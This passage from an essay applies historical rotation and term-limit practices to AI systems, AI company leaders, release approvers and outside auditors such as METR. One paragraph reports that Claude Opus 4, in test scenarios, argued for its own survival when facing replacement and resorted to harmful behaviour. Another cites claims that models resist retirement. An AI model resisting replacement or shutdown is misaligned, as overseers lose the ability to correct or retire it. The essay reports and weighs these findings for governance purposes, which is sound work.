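These figures are only illustrative. The scores came from the same biased judges, although each family supplied two of the eight. Doctors had not finished checking the scores, and the families could rank quite differently on grant applications. Still, a 5% loss seems tolerable for many public jobs, but the fourth family would bring a much larger drop in quality during its year in office.

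A pool of exactly three families has no spare. If the June 2026 shutdown had covered all of Anthropic's models during its turn, the ministry would have had to shorten the gap or bring in a weaker family. A developer can also withhold new models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety measures could catch up. The pause covered new releases, so Anthropic's family could still serve, but with ageing models.

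The three families may not be very independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because any sensible forecaster will be wrong about a real surprise. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models.

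Goel and colleagues' evidence is harder to dismiss because their measure adjusts for accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by ability and compared each with models from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, models from the leading companies are the least likely to catch one another's errors. Three model families would be enough to meet the required gap, but they might still make similar mistakes.

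### Which reasons for rotation still apply?

The best reason to rotate AI systems is that rotation can expose hidden accounts. A model that stays in post has the most information about its own past decisions, like a Venetian official who kept his own ledgers. Having a successor from another model family re-examine a sample of old grants might show, for instance, that the first model consistently marked down short applications. This only works if the successor has access to the records and doesn't share the fault.

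A form of patronage could arise even though a model has no relatives to appoint and can't remember favours unless the operator gives it a memory. Many applicants now write with the help of AI. If the reviewing model scores text from its own model family more highly, applicants who used a related model gain an unintended advantage. Rotation would not remove this advantage, but it would stop the same group of applicants from having it every year. The developer also has an ordinary commercial interest in keeping the contract.

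An AI system's ambition is harder to judge. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model with different values. It preferred ethical means, but turned to harmful behaviour when the testers left it no other option. Wanting to survive is not the same as wanting office, and behaviour in a test may not carry over to a real government post. Still, the results suggest that regular removal could provoke some of the behaviour it was supposed to prevent. Giovan Battista Ridolfi argued against a fixed term for Florence's Standard-bearer on similar grounds.

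A promise of return might help get an AI system to leave office, which favors a gap over permanent retirement. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) argues that retiring models damages efforts to make them act as people intend. Starlight found older Claude models strongly averse to retirement and newer ones much less so, but suspects that the newer ones have adapted in an unhealthy way. A model's statements in an interview are weak evidence of how it would act in office, so these findings do little to settle whether a gap would be safer.

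The hope that a man would govern better if he knew he would soon be a private citizen again doesn't carry over to AI models, which never have to pay the taxes they set or apply for grants under the rules they used. Claude Opus 3, which has a newsletter, has perhaps come closest to a private life, but its old decisions can't harm it there.

### The case against turnover

The main objection to rotation is that it replaces a system the ministry has tested with one it hasn't. After a year, officials know where the old model makes mistakes on their own cases, and they check those places. A replacement could be better on average and still fail in places they don't check. Anthropic advises customers to test a new model thoroughly, well before the old one retires, and gives them at least 60 days' notice of the retirement, about the length of a Florentine prior's term. Changes of auditor in Italy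 led to similar problems.

A mandatory gap between terms would work less well for AI than it did in Venice, where a returning councillor was the same man with more experience. By the time a model family's turn came again, its developer would probably have replaced the version that served before. The ministry would get a newer version than the one it had tested, so it would have to start testing again at every change.

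The ministry could get much of the benefit of turnover by keeping its best system in place and having a model from another family re-examine a sample of its decisions every month. This would require only two model families, and the weaker one would never be in charge. But it would not loosen the first developer's hold on the contract, and officials might stop paying attention to a checker that rarely found anything.

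Records are a further problem because a successor needs them, as the Venetian State Inquisitors learned, but they can also pass on the old system's habits. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that this depends heavily on how the successor uses them. Training a student model directly on another model's answers produced the bias of 23.6%. Training it on that model's choices between pairs of answers produced 5.2%, and merely showing it four sample answers before each question produced none.

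Four examples are far fewer than years of grant decisions, and a model instructed to follow precedent will repeat old mistakes however it learned of them. Still, the difference suggests that a developer could let the next system read the archive but should not train it on the archive, particularly if the old and new systems share a base model.

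## Would rotating the people who run and check AI systems help?

An operator can replace a model every year while the same people keep choosing, instructing and checking the new ones. Those people fall into three groups: the founders, executives and directors who control an AI company; the staff who approve its releases and instruct its models; and outside auditors and regulators. A mandatory gap would work differently for each group, and the definition of a relative would also differ.

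### The people who control the company

A legislature, or shareholders through the company's charter, could require a chief executive to leave after five years and stay away for two. Most of Anthropic's recent models were in service for about a year, so a successor would have time to oversee at least one full generation.

The case for such a rule gets stronger as AI does more of a company's work. Today, a chief executive who wanted to misuse the company's systems would need many employees to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or tell someone. If models did those employees' jobs, a handful of people might be enough. They could also secretly train a model to favour them. A new chief executive with access to the training records might discover this.

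But a founder's control often comes from voting shares, which don't lapse when the job ends. A founder who gave up the title for two years but kept the votes could have the successor dismissed, and would be in much the same position as Cosimo de' Medici between his terms as Standard-bearer. The gap would work only if the founder also handed the votes to someone independent for those two years.

For this purpose, the founder's relatives would include co-founders, executives the founder had promoted, and large investors who usually vote the same way. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed in July 2026, could help identify those investors. Under the bill text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a large, privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. The law doesn't restrict the people on the list, but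 a rule about relatives would need a register of this kind.

Anthropic already has a body that could press for a mandatory gap between offices. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees whom Anthropic describes as independent, selects members of the company's board. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the company chose the first trustees, and serving trustees choose later ones in consultation with Anthropic. The most recent appointee Anthropic announced, in January 2026, was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court (Anthropic, 2026).

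When Anthropic set up the Trust, trustees served one-year terms. A short term does little unless a gap follows it, because the trustees can keep re-electing one another. Florence's accoppiatori had similar control over who succeeded them.

A gap would burden the Trust very little. The trustees don't run the company from day to day, and ten people would be enough to fill five seats with three-year terms and three-year gaps. Taking away departing trustees' vote on their successors would probably help more than a gap would.

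### The people who approve releases and instruct the models

A company could require its own staff to take a gap between terms now, and a regulator could make such a gap a condition of operating. The term should be long enough for someone to follow a model from testing to retirement, perhaps two years. A one-year gap would then put someone else in charge of at least one major release. Since each person could serve only two years in every three, a committee of five would need at least eight qualified people, which a large developer should have.

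Staff could do related work during the gap, as Venetian nobles did, so the company would lose little of their knowledge. Their successors would inherit the files and might find an ignored warning or an unrecorded exception. Each successor should come from a different reporting line, since a deputy who owes a promotion to the outgoing approver has a reason not to examine the old files.

Rotation inside a company can't remove an interest that all its staff share. Every candidate for the committee has the same employer, and many own shares in it. If the whole company is too eager to release a model, changing who approves the release won't make much difference. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, draws a related distinction between internal teams, which know their systems deeply, and outside assessors, who can bring independence of method.

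### Does automation make staff rotation cheaper or emptier?

Automation would probably make rotation easier but less effective. Suppose an AI system runs a company's safety tests, stores the results and records why managers allowed each exception. A new approver could ask it about a decision from two years ago and get an answer in seconds. Venice's State Inquisitors had only their register to consult.

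But the same system might also choose which results go in the summary and draft the recommendation. A new approver who relied on it would be in much the same position as the Inquisitors who relied on Angelo Nicolosi's account of their powers. Anyone who could edit the system's instructions would keep their influence even as the approvers changed.

A gap should therefore apply to permission to change the instructions and the training as well as to the right to approve a release. New approvers would also need the original logs, and they could have a model from another family summarise these separately.

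Automation also weakens staff rotation by reducing the number of people a plan needs. A plan that needs a hundred engineers is hard to keep secret if thirty of them change jobs every year, but if five people and many models can carry it out, there are only five people to rotate.

Outsiders can't easily tell how far a company has moved in this direction. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. That is a different question from who controls the work, but the evidence overlaps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to read it.

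### Would rotation remove the people most willing to object?

A fixed schedule removes a stubborn safety reviewer and a compliant one after the same number of months. But managers usually choose the replacement, so they could pick someone more compliant. And if a reviewer's term ends in March, a company that expects a refusal in February has a good reason to postpone the decision until the reviewer leaves.

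An objector might also lose some legal protection during a gap. The Illinois act forbids developers to punish "covered employees" who report serious dangers to the authorities. According to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide to the act by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the term means staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A reviewer who spent the gap in an unrelated department might no longer qualify. The state's general Whistleblower Act would still apply, but the more specific protection could lapse just when the reviewer was free to speak about the old job.

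On the other hand, people who are leaving anyway have less reason to please their managers. This is one explanation for why Italian auditors approved more cautious accounts in their last term with a client. It applies to staff who run or check AI systems only if their current managers don't control their next post.

Like Venice's Segretario alle voci, a safety reviewer may need protection more than rotation. A company could keep most of the benefit of rotation by guaranteeing a reviewer's full term as well as the gap before reappointment. Managers could not move a reviewer before the term ended, and the board or an outside body would choose the successor. Departing reviewers could leave written objections for their successors and the company's auditor.

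### Existing limits on auditors and experts

Lawmakers have gone further with outside auditors. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for independent audits. The text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* bars a firm from auditing a platform if it has audited that platform, or a company connected to it, for more than ten consecutive years. The auditor must also promise not to sell the platform certain other services for 12 months after the audit. The act dates from 2022, so no firm can reach the ten-year limit before 2032.

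The clause doesn't specify how long the firm must stay away. Read literally, it might let a firm miss one annual audit and come back for another ten years, so that it did 91% of the audits. The EU's rule for financial auditors avoids this by requiring a four-year gap.

The ten-year clause in Article 37 covers companies connected to the platform but doesn't mention firms connected to the auditor. However, the European Union's detailed rules define an "auditing organisation" to include consortium partners and subcontractors. This should make it harder for a firm to evade the limit by becoming its successor's subcontractor, though it is less clear what happens when half of one consortium joins another.

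Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of AI developers, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The requirement starts in January 2028 and applies to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, payment may not depend on the findings, and the lead auditor must sign the report. But the audit clause doesn't limit how many years an auditor can serve or require a gap before reappointment. A developer could keep a friendly auditor indefinitely and drop a difficult one after a single report.

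By August 2026, other American lawmakers were also proposing third-party auditors (Whitford, 2026, *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable*). They could still add a mandatory gap between an auditor's appointments to their proposals.

The United Nations appoints members of its scientific panel on AI for fixed terms. The panel publishes assessments of AI's risks and benefits but does not inspect companies. All 40 members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara's introduction to the panel. The rules also limit how many members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Germany and the United States have two members each, according to a list from IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

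The limit on affiliations restricts only who can serve together, as the Venetian cap on members of one house did. Every term ends on the same day, so in 2029 the UN will have to either reappoint some members or start again with a panel that has no experience, as Florence did with each new Signoria.

### A cooling-off period for auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), one of the most detailed proposals for auditing AI developers, recommends a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and audit organisations, in either direction. Unlike the Venetian gap between terms in the same job, this period would separate two related jobs. It would stop someone from approving a safety policy in June and auditing it in September. It would also make it harder for a company to reward a lenient auditor with a job.

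Brundage and colleagues don't say how long the gap should be. A year would probably be enough for many technical secrets to go out of date, but friendships and shareholdings last longer. Brundage and colleagues deal with shares separately, by barring lead auditors from directly owning any in the company they audit.

They accept that a long wait might exclude too many of the few people who can do the work. They suggest instead letting recent employees of AI companies work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, under a lead auditor with no such ties. They recognize that the lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does everything. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings might discourage this, since a signature requirement appears to have improved results in financial auditing.

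Miles Brundage, the paper's first author, is an example of how people move around this field. He worked on policy at OpenAI before founding AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). A strict rule could keep people with this kind of experience out of auditing for a time, and they are often the ones who know where to look for problems.

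If the Florentine bar on relatives were applied to audit organisations, an organisation's relatives would be others with the same funder, investor or recent employer, which in AI could cover most of the field. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. A Venetian gap would allow METR to be replaced by another organisation from the same building with the same donors, but a Florentine gap would not.

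### Are there enough people?

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. They estimate that METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research, another evaluator, has 15 to 20. The organisations also specialise, with Apollo concentrating on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, for example, so one could not simply take over the other's work when a mandatory gap began.

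In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If each evaluator stayed for three years and a third of the team changed every year, the number of people needed would depend on the length of the required gap between terms and on how many companies had such a team.

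| Companies with a team of six | Evaluators inside at any time | People needed with a 1-year gap | People needed with a 3-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 18 | 24 | 36 |

METR could manage this at one company, but covering three would take most or all of its staff. If the gap applied only to returning to the same company, 18 people could in theory rotate among the three with nobody idle. Companies may not accept this, because an evaluator who had just spent three years reading one developer's secrets would go straight to a competitor. They would probably demand a break between clients, and then the numbers in the table would apply again.

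Rotating individuals still looks more practical than rotating whole organisations. It addresses the friendships that worry Gyges and lets METR keep its files and methods. The Italian evidence on audit partners suggests that changing the person can matter more than changing the firm. But rotating individuals would not make METR less dependent on Anthropic's goodwill.

### Access that the company controls

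METR's reviews of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 show how much a review depends on access. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on its models with some material removed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. They worked only from the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

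They agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But the internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A new auditor with no ties to the company and only the public report would probably have rated the monitoring higher, so access mattered more than independence in this case.

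Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced the six METR staff and said that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), although it can still require some redactions.

Anthropic used that right within weeks. In the November assessment of AI's effect on research, it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered. Readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust, which makes it more important that a second auditor eventually sees the same files.

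So far, repeated work with Anthropic doesn't seem to have made METR uncritical. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report in May and expected changes to the public version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk from the company's July models had been low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, a few critical reviews can't rule out METR gradually becoming more lenient, and the embedded team had been in place for only weeks.

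Gyges's stronger objection is that Anthropic can withdraw the evaluators' access whenever it likes. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Brundage and colleagues raise the same concern more generally, that evaluators may soften their findings because they need good relations with a developer to see its next model.

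A mandatory gap could make this worse if the company chose the replacement. At every changeover, it could replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one and present the change as good governance. A gap would be safer if the law guaranteed auditors access and they were paid from an industry levy, one of several alternatives to payment by the audited company that Brundage and colleagues list. A regulator could then draw the next auditor by lot from an approved list, as Florence drew its priors.
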